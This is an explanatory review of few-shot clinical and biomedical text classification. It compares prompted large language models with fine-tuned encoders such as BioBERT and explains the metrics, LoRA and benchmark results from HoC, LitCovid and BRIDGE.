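# Few-shot classification of clinical and biomedical text: prompted large language models compared with fine-tuned models, and how far their labels can be trusted

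## Clinical text classification, prompting and fine-tuning

Clinical text classification means automatically assigning labels from a fixed list to medical writing such as hospital notes, imaging and pathology reports, patients' messages and research abstracts. The labels are used for billing, finding patients who qualify for a study, flagging dangerous findings and sorting literature. For most of the field's history, working classifiers were models trained on examples that people had labelled by hand. With large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply to written instructions, a user can instead describe the task in words, perhaps add a few worked examples, and take the reply as the label. Researchers disagree about whether an instruction can replace the labelled examples, and much of the disagreement comes from loose use of the terms.

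### Labels, negation and hedging

A radiologist might write in a chest X-ray report, "No pneumothorax; a small left pleural effusion cannot be excluded." The radiologist is reporting that there is no pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) but that there may be a pleural effusion (fluid in the same space).

A binary task has two possible labels, such as yes or no for "Does the report describe a pneumothorax?" The answer for the example sentence is no, but a program that only searches for the word "pneumothorax" gets it wrong because the word appears. A multi-class task has three or more labels, and exactly one applies. If the labels are effusion absent, uncertain or present, the right one for the example sentence is "uncertain". In a multi-label task, any number of labels can apply. *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification* (Sakai and Lam, 2026) describes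 one in which a model marks each chest X-ray report for thirteen abnormalities and for "no finding".

The hedge is hard to label if every label in such a list has to be yes or no. Someone must decide whether "cannot be excluded" counts as an effusion, and another hospital may decide differently. Those decisions go into the reference labels, the labels (usually assigned by people) against which researchers score a classifier. Agrawal, Hegselmann and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Clinical Information Extractors*, note that clinical annotation guidelines often run to several pages. On one set of trial abstracts that they used, the human annotators reached only 0.59 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A classifier's score therefore measures its agreement with particular people who followed particular rules. Researchers can also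 classify the hedge itself, as in *Data-Efficient Language Model for Assessing Pulmonary Embolism Diagnostic Certainty From Radiology Reports*, where the label is the degree of certainty a report expresses about a clot in the arteries of the lung.

### How a fine-tuned encoder assigns a label

An encoder model is a comparatively small language model that turns text into vectors, or lists of numbers. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known one, whose many descendants make up the BERT family. During pretraining, which needs no human labels, a word in the middle of a text is masked and the model predicts it from the words on both sides (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). Researchers then fine-tune the model by adding one output layer and continuing the training on labelled examples of the task, which changes the model's weights, the adjustable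 numbers inside it.

To classify the effusion sentence with the trained model, software first splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and puts a special marker in front. The model turns the marker and each token into vectors, and its layers repeatedly update every vector using the others, so the vector for "pneumothorax" comes out differently after "No" than after "large". The output layer then computes one score per class from the marker's final vector. The softmax function converts these scores to probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, scores of 0.5 for absent, 2.0 for uncertain and 1.0 for present give probabilities of 0.14, 0.63 and 0.23. The model assigns the label with the highest probability, which here is uncertain.

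Cross-entropy loss measures how wrong those probabilities are during training. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the reference label. If the annotators chose "uncertain", the loss is −ln 0.63, about 0.46; if they chose "present", it is −ln 0.23, about 1.5. An optimisation algorithm works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss and moves the weight a small step that way. It repeats this over many examples, usually in several passes through the training set. In a multi-label task, the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−score), converts each label's score into its own probability, and the loss treats every label as a separate yes-or-no question. Sakai and Lam report this set-up for the chest X-ray classifier with fourteen labels.

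A classifier of this kind returns only labels from its list, each with a probability. Adding a label requires new examples and more training. Its input window is also short, though Clinical-Longformer, one of the models in Sakai and Lam's review, raised the limit from 512 tokens to 4,096 to fit long hospital notes. The pretraining text matters too. BERT's pretraining was continued on biomedical articles to make BioBERT and on clinical notes to make ClinicalBERT, while GatorTron was trained using more than 82 billion words of de-identified clinical text.

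### How a prompted LLM assigns a label

A GPT-type LLM continues a text one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. No part of the model is specific to effusions or to any list of labels, so everything specific to the task is in the prompt, the text that the user supplies.

Vahdati, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding large language models for radiology*, give example prompts for classifying a head-scan report. The report describes a skull fracture, a swelling of blood under the scalp and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the surface of the brain), and it rules out bleeding within the brain tissue. Their zero-shot prompt, which has no labelled examples, tells the model to act as a neuroradiologist, asks whether there is any bleeding inside the skull and of what type, and then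 gives the report. The correct answer is yes, subarachnoid haemorrhage, but the scalp swelling and the mention of bleeding that was ruled out could mislead a model. Their few-shot prompt places two other reports, each with its answer, before the new one. Neither prompt changes the model's weights, which is how Vahdati and colleagues distinguish prompting from fine-tuning. The model therefore does not retain the examples for the next request.

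A prompted LLM replies with text, which a program then has to convert into a label. When Agrawal and colleagues asked GPT-3, OpenAI's LLM of 2020, to expand the abbreviation "RA", it could produce "right atria" where the answer list had "right atrium". Their program chose the listed answer that shared the longest run of characters with the reply. Including a worked example in the prompt makes this conversion easier because the model tends to copy the example's format. For lists of medications, one example cut the conversion program from 32 lines of code to 8. The model can still give a reply that fits no label, which a classifier with a softmax layer cannot do. It also may not give a probability for its label, and whether a confidence figure obtained in some other way is reliable is a separate question.

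### Which model, and how it is adapted

Comparing LLMs with fine-tuning conflates two choices, the type of model and how it is adapted, because both LLMs and encoders can be prompted or fine-tuned. Sakai and Lam's review includes examples of the less familiar combinations, prompted encoders and fine-tuned LLMs. The HealthPrompt system classified clinical text by giving prompt templates to ClinicalBERT, an encoder, without training it on the task. Another team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on just twelve interview samples, and it detected depression better than zero-shot GPT-4. Prompt-tuning combines elements of prompting and fine-tuning by freezing the LLM's weights and training only a set of vectors that replace the written prompt.

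Fine-tuning an LLM used to be too expensive for most hospitals. Full fine-tuning of GPT-3 updates all 175 billion of its parameters, and the usual optimisers also store a running average of the gradient, and of its square, for each one. Low-rank adaptation, introduced in *LoRA* (2021), avoids most of this. A weight matrix W turns an input vector a into the output Wa. LoRA freezes W and adds a correction, so that the output becomes Wa + BAa. The matrix A reduces the input to a few dimensions (their number is the rank), B expands the result to full size again, and training changes only A and B.

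*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trainable parameters for one such matrix as the rank multiplied by the sum of the input and output sizes. With 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs and a rank of 8, that makes 65,536 trainable parameters instead of 16,777,216, a 256-fold reduction. For GPT-3 as a whole, *LoRA* reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters and a threefold reduction in memory, with quality equal to or better than full fine-tuning on the four models tested. After training, developers can add the product BA into W, so the adapted model runs no slower than the original. A variant, QLoRA, also stores the frozen weights at a lower precision of four bits each. According to Vahdati and colleagues, this lets developers fine-tune a model with 65 billion parameters on a single 48-gigabyte graphics processor, which a hospital can keep on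 site with its patient data.

### Measures of accuracy

For a given label, let TP (true positives) be the number of texts that correctly received it, FP (false positives) the number that wrongly received it, and FN (false negatives) the number that should have received it but did not. Precision is TP/(TP + FP), the share of assigned labels that are correct. Recall, which clinicians call sensitivity, is TP/(TP + FN), the share of true cases that the classifier finds. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN). It is closer to the lower of the two, so a classifier needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1.

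Rewording a prompt can trade precision for recall. *Decoding Complications* tested LLMs on free-text entries in stroke registries, using a scheme of 89 detailed labels. A revised prompt lowered GPT-5.4's precision from 95.3% to 91.9% but raised its recall from 83.3% to 92.9%, which increased F1 from 88.9% to 92.4%. Whether the revised prompt is better depends on the use, which F1 does not take into account. The change helps a safety registry that must not miss complications, but it gives a team that checks every flagged entry by hand more false alarms to clear.

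When a classifier gives each text a score, the user can choose the threshold above which a text counts as positive. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate, the share of negative texts wrongly flagged as positive, for every possible threshold. The area under this curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall over the same thresholds. At chance, the area under it equals the share of positives in the data.

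The areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves can give very different impressions when positives are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 reports describe a clot, and at some threshold a classifier flags 9 of them along with 50 of the other 990. Recall is 90% and the false positive rate is only 5%, which looks excellent on an ROC curve. But precision is only 15% (9 of 59), so about six in seven flagged reports are false alarms. An LLM that returns labels without scores gives only one point on each curve, so neither area can be calculated.

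Micro-F1 and macro-F1 are two ways to combine results across several classes. Micro-F1 pools all decisions before computing one score. Macro-F1 computes F1 for each class and takes the unweighted average. For example, a set of 100 reports on effusion might contain 70 absent, 25 present and 5 uncertain. Classifier A labels all five uncertain reports as present and gets the rest right. Classifier B labels five of the absent reports as present and gets the rest right, including all five uncertain ones.

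| | Reports | Classifier A, F1 | Classifier B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 70 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Present | 25 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Uncertain | 5 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Micro-F1 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Macro-F1 | 100 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

Each classifier makes five mistakes, so both have a micro-F1 of 0.95. (When each text has exactly one label, micro-F1 over all classes equals accuracy.) Classifier A never finds an uncertain report, which lowers its macro-F1 but doesn't show in its micro-F1. Macro-F1 is less stable, though, because five reports determine a third of the score.

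The same gap appears in real data. In the abbreviation task of Agrawal and colleagues, a rule that always picks an abbreviation's most common meaning, regardless of the note, scores 0.79 on accuracy and 0.28 on macro-F1. GPT-3 scored 0.86 and 0.69, an improvement of only 0.07 in accuracy but 0.41 in macro-F1.

### GPT-3 on medical text

GPT-3 had done well on many general-language tasks from a handful of examples in the prompt, but it performed poorly in an early test on five biomedical datasets. Jiménez Gutiérrez, McNeal and colleagues (2022) cite that test in *Thinking about GPT-3 In-Context Learning for Biomedical IE?* and tried to give the model a better chance. For each test text, they retrieved the most similar labelled examples to put in the prompt. They also compared eight prompt variants per dataset and, for the relation tasks, corrected the model's bias towards particular labels.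 They compared GPT-3 with three encoders fine-tuned on the same 100 labelled examples. They chose every setting by cross-validation within those 100, because using a large extra labelled set for tuning would have defeated the purpose of a few-shot test.

The encoders scored higher than GPT-3 on average. PubMedBERT, which was pretrained on biomedical articles, averaged an F1 of 68.2 on finding the names of diseases, chemicals and genes, compared with 51.5 for GPT-3. The general-purpose encoder RoBERTa-large averaged 47.4 on classifying the relation between two named things, such as whether and how two drugs interact, compared with 36.0 for GPT-3. On a dataset of links between genes and diseases, however, GPT-3 scored 66.0, higher than PubMedBERT's 60.2 but lower than RoBERTa-large's 70.3.

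Much of the shortfall came from texts with nothing to find. Up to half the sentences in one disease dataset mention no disease. When Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues removed those sentences, GPT-3's recall rose from 35.0 to 59.3, while RoBERTa-large's rose only from 68.7 to 72.9. Examples with an empty answer had made GPT-3 more likely to give empty answers, even for sentences that named a disease. On drug interactions it made the opposite error and rarely answered "none", which left its precision at 9.6%. This is a serious weakness for clinical use, because most reports lack most findings.

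In the same year, Agrawal and colleagues reached a much more hopeful conclusion using later versions of GPT-3. Given one example, GPT-3 extracted medications from clinical notes with a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.92, compared with 0.73 and 0.67 for an existing software tool. GPT-3 also beat a fine-tuned PubMedBERT on most details of a prescription, such as route and frequency. They also used GPT-3 to label the abbreviation data and fine-tuned PubMedBERT on those labels. The resulting smaller model reached an accuracy of 0.90, compared with 0.86 for GPT-3.

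Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues called the gap between the two sets of results surprising and left its cause open. Differences in study design seem to explain some of it. Jiménez Gutiérrez's group used the original GPT-3, whereas Agrawal and colleagues mostly used a version trained to follow instructions. The fine-tuned models differed too. The PubMedBERT model that did worse on prescriptions was trained on only ten annotated notes from a different collection.

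The scoring method also affects which model does better. Agrawal and colleagues tested how well models identified the treatments compared in a clinical trial. When they scored the answers word by word, PubMedBERT trained on 4,800 abstracts scored 0.69 and zero-shot GPT-3 scored 0.61. When they scored whether the list of treatment groups was right, GPT-3 succeeded on 17 of 20 abstracts, and PubMedBERT on about a third, even under assumptions that favoured it. Twenty abstracts is a small sample, but the reversal is large.

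Despite the promising results, GPT-3 tended to list active medications when asked for the discontinued ones in a note that had none. In these experiments, GPT-3 mainly picked up the answer format and the available labels from worked examples, and little about medicine. When the task was to decide what a pronoun in a note referred to, one example raised precision from 0.58 to 0.77, and an example with a deliberately wrong answer raised it to 0.78. When labelling medications as active, discontinued or neither, GPT-3 seldom used "neither" unless the example had included it. Showing all three statuses raised macro-F1 from 0.62 to 0.71, and showing all three with the answers shuffled still gave 0.66.

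### The disagreement in 2026

In a review published in *JMIR AI* in February 2026, Sakai and Lam conclude that LLMs "consistently outperform traditional machine learning approaches" in health care text classification. They count BERT and its relatives as LLMs, and of the 65 papers they reviewed, 35 relied on fine-tuning and 17 on prompting. Much of the evidence therefore concerns fine-tuned models, many of them encoders, so the conclusion cannot be taken as a verdict for prompting. They also classify each paper only by its best-performing method, cover work only up to the third quarter of 2024, and list limited comparison with traditional methods among the literature's weaknesses. In some of the papers, fine-tuning did better than prompting. For example, a fine-tuned BioBERT beat few-shot GPT-4 at grading the strength of health advice in research articles.

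Several studies from 2026 find that prompted LLMs perform well below fine-tuned models. In *Depression subtype classification from social media posts*, the best fine-tuned encoder reached a macro-F1 of 0.957 and the best few-shot LLM 0.765. The LLMs had at most eight billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models. In *Decoding Complications*, GPT-5.4, prompted on the stroke registries, reached an F1 of 96.5% on 300 held-out entries. Performance also varied between models of the same size. In that study's development test, two models with 27 billion parameters, Qwen 3.5 and the medical model MedGemma, scored 87.2% and 64.4% respectively.

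*Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection* compares few-shot prompting with fine-tuning on Spanish-language psychiatric records. A non-LLM baseline beat every few-shot LLM, the best of which, Mistral-small, had a macro-F1 of 0.74. Fine-tuning raised the same model to 0.86, which suggests that its weaker few-shot performance was largely due to the adaptation method rather than the model itself.

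Fine-tuned encoders do not always beat older methods either. In the study of pulmonary embolism reports, with little training data, BioBERT and RoBERTa-large reached F1 scores of 0.26 to 0.52, while support vector machines and random forests reached 0.59 to 0.67. ClinicalBERT reached 0.87. It has the same architecture as BioBERT, and the study attributes the difference between them to pretraining. BioBERT was pretrained on journal articles, and ClinicalBERT on hospital notes that included radiology reports.

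## Two broad benchmarks: biomedical abstracts and patient records

A result from one task at one hospital may not hold elsewhere, so benchmarks score many models on a fixed collection of tasks. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations*, compared prompted LLMs with fine-tuned models on 12 public datasets, most of them built from research articles. The journal version appeared in *Nature Communications* in April 2025. Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *BRIDGE*, tested 95 LLMs on 87 tasks built from patient records and online consultations in nine languages. They prompted every model and trained none for a particular task, so BRIDGE provides evidence about how to prompt and which tasks are hard, but no direct comparison with fine-tuning.

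### Labelling abstracts about cancer and COVID-19

Chen and colleagues tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and two open models with 13 billion parameters each, LLaMA 2 and PMC-LLaMA. PMC-LLaMA is a LLaMA model further pretrained on 4.8 million biomedical papers and 30,000 medical textbooks. All four models are now several generations old, so their scores don't show what a 2026 model can do.

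In two of the 12 datasets, the task is to label whole documents by topic. HoC (Hallmarks of Cancer) has ten labels for abilities that tumours acquire, such as resisting cell death and avoiding immune destruction, with 1,108 training documents and 315 test documents. LitCovid has seven topic labels for articles about COVID-19, with 24,960 training documents and 2,500 test documents. In both datasets, a document can have several labels, and the main measure is macro-F1.

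Chen and colleagues represented fine-tuning with the best results published before the rise of LLMs. For HoC and LitCovid, these came from systems built on BioBERT. Chen and colleagues copied the scores from the original study without retraining the systems.

| Macro-F1 | HoC | LitCovid |
|---|---|---|
| BioBERT-based systems, fine-tuned | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4, one fixed example | 0.71 | 0.59 |
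| GPT-4, five fixed examples | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5, five fixed examples | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LLaMA 2, no examples | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| LLaMA 2, one fixed example | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| LLaMA 2, five fixed examples | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| LLaMA 2, fine-tuned | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| PMC-LLaMA, fine-tuned | 0.42 | 0.43 |

The BioBERT-based systems beat GPT-4 by about 0.18 on HoC and 0.28 on LitCovid. The HoC result is more relevant to a small research team, which could plausibly label 1,108 abstracts but probably not 24,960. Fixed examples made almost no difference to GPT-4's scores on either dataset.

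Fine-tuning LLaMA 2 on the same training sets raised its scores a great deal, but only to about the level GPT-4 reached without any training. Labelled data alone therefore cannot explain the advantage of the BioBERT-based systems. Chen and colleagues describe the earlier systems in general as much more sophisticated than simple fine-tuning, which might account for some of the difference. On a dataset of disease names, however, the extra engineering added little. An ordinary fine-tuned BioBERT scored an F1 of 0.892, compared with 0.909 for the best published system and 0.639 for GPT-4 at its best. Chen and colleagues give no such comparison for HoC or LitCovid.

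Newer open models have done much better after fine-tuning on other classification tasks. In *An evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 12 of them with LoRA, at the same learning rate as Chen and colleagues. The three classification datasets covered adverse drug events, categories of biomedical literature and health-related advice. Most F1 scores were above 0.9, although one model with seven billion parameters scored only 0.67 on adverse drug events. Poor results after fine-tuning are therefore not typical of LLMs in general. But Zhan and colleagues did not use HoC or LitCovid, or compare the models with encoders or prompted LLMs, so their scores do not show which approach is best.

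Across the 12 datasets in the benchmark of Chen and colleagues, the earlier fine-tuned systems averaged 0.65. The best LLM averaged 0.46 with no examples, 0.48 with one and 0.49 with five. The article's introduction instead gives 0.51 as the best average for zero-shot and few-shot prompting, but its results section gives 0.51 as the average of LLaMA 2 after fine-tuning. The main table supports the results section, since GPT-4's twelve scores with five examples average 0.486.

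These averages are a poor guide to classification because they combine F1, accuracy and ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording a generated text shares with a reference text. In summarising research articles, the fine-tuned model BART scored 0.43 on ROUGE-L and GPT-4 scored 0.24. Yet two hospital residents, who rated 50 summaries from each model without knowing which model had produced them, gave GPT-4's summaries 4.83 out of 5 for accuracy and BART's 4.76. They found GPT-4's summaries more readable but less complete. On questions from the US medical licensing examination, GPT-4 had an accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the earlier system. On HoC and LitCovid alone, the averages are 0.89 for the fine-tuned systems and 0.66 for GPT-4 with five examples, a wider gap than across all 12 datasets.

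Chen and colleagues argue that the existing datasets suit fine-tuned models and may be unfair to LLMs. A model trained on 24,960 articles can learn how the annotators distinguished two topics, which a short description may not explain. Some of GPT-4's errors on LitCovid could therefore be reasonable labels that broke the annotators' conventions. Such errors still matter when adding new articles to an existing collection, because the labels need to follow its conventions. But someone looking for articles to read may not care about those conventions, so macro-F1 could understate how useful GPT-4 is to them.

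### Choosing examples by similarity

These tests used the same examples, drawn at random from the training set, in every prompt. Chen and colleagues also tried nearest-neighbour selection, which picks different examples for each document. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues had used this method with GPT-3.

First, an embedding model turns each training document and the new document into vectors. Documents with similar content tend to get vectors pointing in similar directions. A program then computes the cosine similarity between the new document's vector u and each training vector v, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, u·v/(‖u‖‖v‖). It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, if the new document had the vector (3, 4) and two training documents had (4, 3) and (4, −3), the similarities would be 24/25, or 0.96, and 0,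 so the program would choose the document at (4, 3). Real embeddings have many more dimensions. Finally, the program puts the one, two or five most similar documents in the prompt with their reference labels.

Choosing similar examples for the prompt worked well on LitCovid. GPT-4's macro-F1 was 0.59 with one fixed example, 0.65 with the single most similar example and 0.71 with the five most similar. Five fixed examples gave only 0.61, so most of the improvement came from the choice of examples rather than their number. GPT-3.5 improved less, from 0.60 with one fixed example to 0.65 with the five most similar.

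Similar articles probably help because they show the model how the annotators handled close cases. If so, a much simpler method might capture some of the benefit without an LLM, by giving each new article the labels most common among the articles most similar to it. Chen and colleagues do not report that comparison, so it is unclear how much GPT-4 itself contributed.

Nearest-neighbour selection also needs a labelled collection to search. The prompt contained five labelled articles, but the program chose them from LitCovid's 24,960 labelled training articles, which a fine-tuned model would also use. Calling the result "few-shot" therefore understates the labelling work behind it. With the same labels available, the BioBERT-based system still scored almost 0.19 higher. The method suits a group that has a labelled archive and does not want to train a model, but it is little help to a group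 with no labelled data.

Choosing similar examples did not help on every task. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were worse at finding the names of diseases and chemicals when given the most similar example than when given a fixed one. On yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts, GPT-4 reached an accuracy of about 0.75 with five similar examples and 0.76 with five fixed ones.

Examples also make prompts longer, and users pay by the token. At 2023 prices, Chen and colleagues put the cost of labelling 100 abstracts, with five examples in the prompt, at around $10 for GPT-4 and $0.16 for GPT-3.5, both 2023 models. PubMed, the main index of biomedical articles, grows by about 5,000 articles a day, so labelling each day's new articles would have cost about $500 with GPT-4 and $8 with GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was nevertheless slightly better on LitCovid when both models had the same fixed examples.

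### The BRIDGE benchmark

Research abstracts are edited prose, whereas hospital notes are full of abbreviations, fragments and local shorthand. Wu and colleagues built BRIDGE because most medical benchmarks use examination questions or research articles. It has 87 tasks, drawn from 59 datasets with 138,472 test samples. Of these tasks, 68 use hospital notes or clinical case reports and 19 use online conversations between patients and doctors. English has 35 tasks, Chinese 16 and Spanish 14, while Japanese, German, Russian, French, Norwegian and Portuguese have three to five each.

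Wu and colleagues prompted every model in three ways: with instructions alone, with five randomly chosen labelled examples, and with a request to reason step by step before answering. A model's overall score is its average over all 87 tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows six of the models. A reply is valid if the scoring program could extract an answer from it in the required format.

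| | Score, no examples | Score, five examples | Score, step-by-step request | Valid replies, no examples | Valid replies, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.8 | 55.5 | 40.5 | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| GPT-4o | 44.2 | 52.6 | 40.7 | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.2 | 51.4 | 42.1 | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.0 | 43.5 | 29.4 | 84.4% | 98.5% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 14.2 | 33.1 | 13.3 | 56.1% | 95.7% |
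| OpenThinker3 7B | 19.8 | 13.0 | 18.4 | 80.3% | 89.1% |

Five examples improved 91 of the 95 models, and 64 of them gained more than 20% relative to their scores without examples. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 55.5, the highest score in the study. These gains cannot be compared directly with the apparently much smaller effect on HoC, where examples did not help GPT-4, because the two benchmarks contain different mixtures of tasks. In BRIDGE, examples were especially helpful for extraction, in which a model must find the relevant words in a note and record details such as timing or severity. The average gain of 11.7 points across all tasks is therefore not an estimate of the gain in classification.

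Clinical text seems harder for DeepSeek-R1 than medical licensing questions, but by less than a comparison by Wu and colleagues suggests. They contrast the model's score of 92 on the licensing questions with its 44.2 on BRIDGE, and call the difference sobering. The two scores are not on the same scale, because the first is an accuracy, whereas the BRIDGE score also includes F1 and ROUGE, and ROUGE is often low even for good text. On BRIDGE's classification tasks alone, DeepSeek-R1 had an average accuracy of 68.4%.

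Extra training on medical text did not reliably help in either benchmark. PMC-LLaMA scored well below LLaMA 2 on HoC after the same fine-tuning. In BRIDGE, UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B, scored 20.2 without examples, compared with 29.0 for the general-purpose version. MedGemma 27B scored 40.8 and the general-purpose Gemma 3 27B scored 39.9, a difference too small to rule out chance. Wu and colleagues point to outdated base models and to training data that came mostly from research literature and seldom from patient records. The second explanation fits the earlier result on pulmonary embolism reports, where the encoder pretrained on hospital notes did far better than the one pretrained on journal articles.

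BRIDGE as published does not compare prompting with task-specific fine-tuning. The score tables in its supplement cover only prompted models, and Wu and colleagues leave fine-tuning to later work. BRIDGE keeps a dataset's official test set where one exists, so readers can sometimes find a trained model's score for comparison in older literature. For the other datasets, Wu and colleagues drew their own test samples, so older scores are not directly comparable.

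The newest models in the published tables date from September 2025, so the scores given here do not cover models released in 2026. Wu and colleagues maintain an online leaderboard for later models. The tables also omit some strong 2025 models, including OpenAI's o3, because the hospitals could not run them within systems that meet US privacy rules for patient data.

### Replies that are not usable labels

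A program written to read a single letter, such as C, may fail on a reply that discusses every option before choosing one. Chen and colleagues read the models' replies and sorted the unusable ones into three groups. Missing replies contain no answer. Inconsistent replies answer the question in the wrong format, such as "SUBSTRATE" when the prompt called for the code CPR:9. Hallucinated replies, as they use the term, do not address the request at all. For example, when LLaMA 2 was prompted to choose topics for an article, one of its replies was a request for the list of relevant topics.

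Without examples, LLaMA 2 gave hallucinated replies for 102 of the 315 HoC test documents (32%) and inconsistent ones for another 69 (22%). One example in the prompt cut these counts to 0 and 23. GPT-4 gave no replies of either kind on HoC, and Chen and colleagues found none from the fine-tuned models. LLaMA 2 remained inaccurate even with the example, with a macro-F1 of 0.31.

When the model gave an answer in an unexpected form, Chen and colleagues extracted it by hand so that the model got credit. A hospital that processes thousands of notes automatically would lose some of those answers, so it may get lower scores than the published ones with the same model and prompts.

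Wu and colleagues used scripts throughout. In classification tasks, they replaced each invalid reply with a label drawn at random from the permitted list, which gives a model some credit for replies that contain no usable answer. If a share v of replies is valid, a is the accuracy of those replies and the task has k labels, the expected accuracy is va + (1 − v)/k. For example, if 60% of a model's replies on a yes-or-no task are valid and 80% of those are right, the model has answered correctly in 48% of cases, but its expected score is 68%. Random replacement favours weak models, particularly on tasks with few labels. It matters much less for the leading models. Of the six that scored highest without examples, five gave valid replies at least 98.9% of the time, and the other, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 94.4%.

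The share of valid replies also helps explain why examples raised scores. With five examples, OpenBioLLM 8B more than doubled its score and its share of valid replies rose from 56% to 96%, so much of its improvement may have come from better formatting. Gemini 1.5 Pro already gave valid replies 99.4% of the time, so its gain must have come mainly from better answers.

The four models that did worse when given examples were all reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and none had more than 20 billion parameters. In two of them, the share of valid replies fell, from 92% to 77% and from 88% to 67%. A third, OpenThinker3, scored lower even though more of its replies were valid.

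### Asking for step-by-step reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, improved only 11 of the 95 models, by at most 2.1 points. GPT-4o's score fell from 44.2 to 40.7. Formatting caused part of the decline, because the share of valid replies fell for 62 models, most sharply for the medical model BioMistral 7B, from 91% to 24%. But GPT-4o still gave valid replies 98.7% of the time, so its answers must have been worse. Wu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models lacked the medical knowledge to support several steps of reasoning and were more likely to invent facts along the way.

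Developers can also train reasoning into a model. The first models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family let users switch a "thinking" mode on or off, so the same model can be compared with and without it. When the prompt contained no examples, thinking raised the overall score of the 8-billion-parameter version from 33.9 to 40.0 and its classification accuracy from 61.7% to 67.4%. The 32-billion-parameter version's overall score rose less, from 39.3 to 41.0.

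With five examples in the prompt, the advantage of thinking disappeared. The smaller model scored 45.2 with thinking and 45.5 without, and the larger one scored 47.4 and 48.9. Thinking was slightly worse in seven of the eight model sizes that Wu and colleagues tested in both modes, possibly because the examples clarify much of what a model would otherwise have to work out about the task. Adding five labelled notes to the prompt was more effective than turning on thinking.

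Wu and colleagues also found that, among 21 recent large models, those that wrote longer replies tended to be more accurate on English classification tasks. The models also differed in size and training, so this does not show that longer reasoning caused the higher accuracy.

### Classification, coding and other kinds of task

The best score for each kind of task, without examples, ranged from 9.9 to 87.6.

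| Kind of task | Main measure | Best score, no examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one statement follows from another | Accuracy | 87.6 |
| Text classification | Accuracy | 70.9 |
| Finding names of diseases, drugs and so on | F1 | 49.4 |
| Rating how similar two texts are | Accuracy | 48.5 |
| Summarising | ROUGE | 34.7 |
| Extracting events and their details | F1 | 31.8 |
| Answering patients' questions | ROUGE | 18.4 |
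| Assigning standard medical codes | Accuracy or F1 | 9.9 |

Medical coding resembles classification in that the model must assign an entry from a fixed list, but the list may be a system such as ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, which has thousands of entries. A prompt can define five labels but not thousands of codes, so the model must have learned the codes in training. Five examples can show only a few codes, and scores stayed at around 15 when the prompt included them. Codes also depend on local rules that may not have been in a general-purpose model's training data.

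The classification average also needs some caution because it includes tasks in which the answer is not in the text, such as predicting from a patient's notes whether the patient will die. The main measure, accuracy, can also hide failures on rare labels.

The overall ranking is a poor way to choose a classifier. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had the highest classification accuracy, 70.9%, but its overall score was only 37.2, well below GPT-4o's 44.2. It fell furthest behind on writing tasks and extraction. Someone who needs labels would do better to compare classification scores and then test the leading models on their own notes. Small differences at the top of the overall ranking also mean little. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked first without examples at 44.8, but its 95% confidence interval (44.1 to 45.6) overlaps with GPT-4o's (43.4 to 45.0).

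### Differences between languages

GPT-4o averaged 64.7 on the Russian tasks, 47.2 on the English ones and 25.4 on the Chinese ones. Each language has different tasks, so these averages don't show that GPT-4o reads Russian better than English. A language whose tasks mostly involve choosing between a few labels will have a higher average than one whose tasks involve extraction or written answers.

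MedNLI, which is in English, and RuMedNLI, its full Russian translation, allow a fairer comparison. In both, the task is to decide whether the second of two statements follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "The patient has never smoked" contradicts "The patient is a heavy smoker." Every model that Wu and colleagues tested scored higher on the English version.

This is good evidence that the same model can do worse when only the language changes. The drop may occur because the models are weaker in Russian, or because the translation introduced errors and unnatural wording that make the original labels harder to recover. It could also be larger or smaller for notes that doctors originally wrote in Russian. Whatever the cause, a hospital that works in another language cannot assume that a model will do as well there as it did on an English benchmark.

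The choice of model also matters. Twelve of the 20 models with the best average across languages were Qwen2 or Qwen3 models or derivatives of them. Medical models trained mainly on English, such as BioMistral and Me-LLaMA, did comparatively badly in other languages.

### Whether the models had already seen the test data

LLM training data may include public benchmarks, a problem researchers call contamination. If the data include the test documents with their labels, a high score may reflect memorization rather than an ability to label new text.

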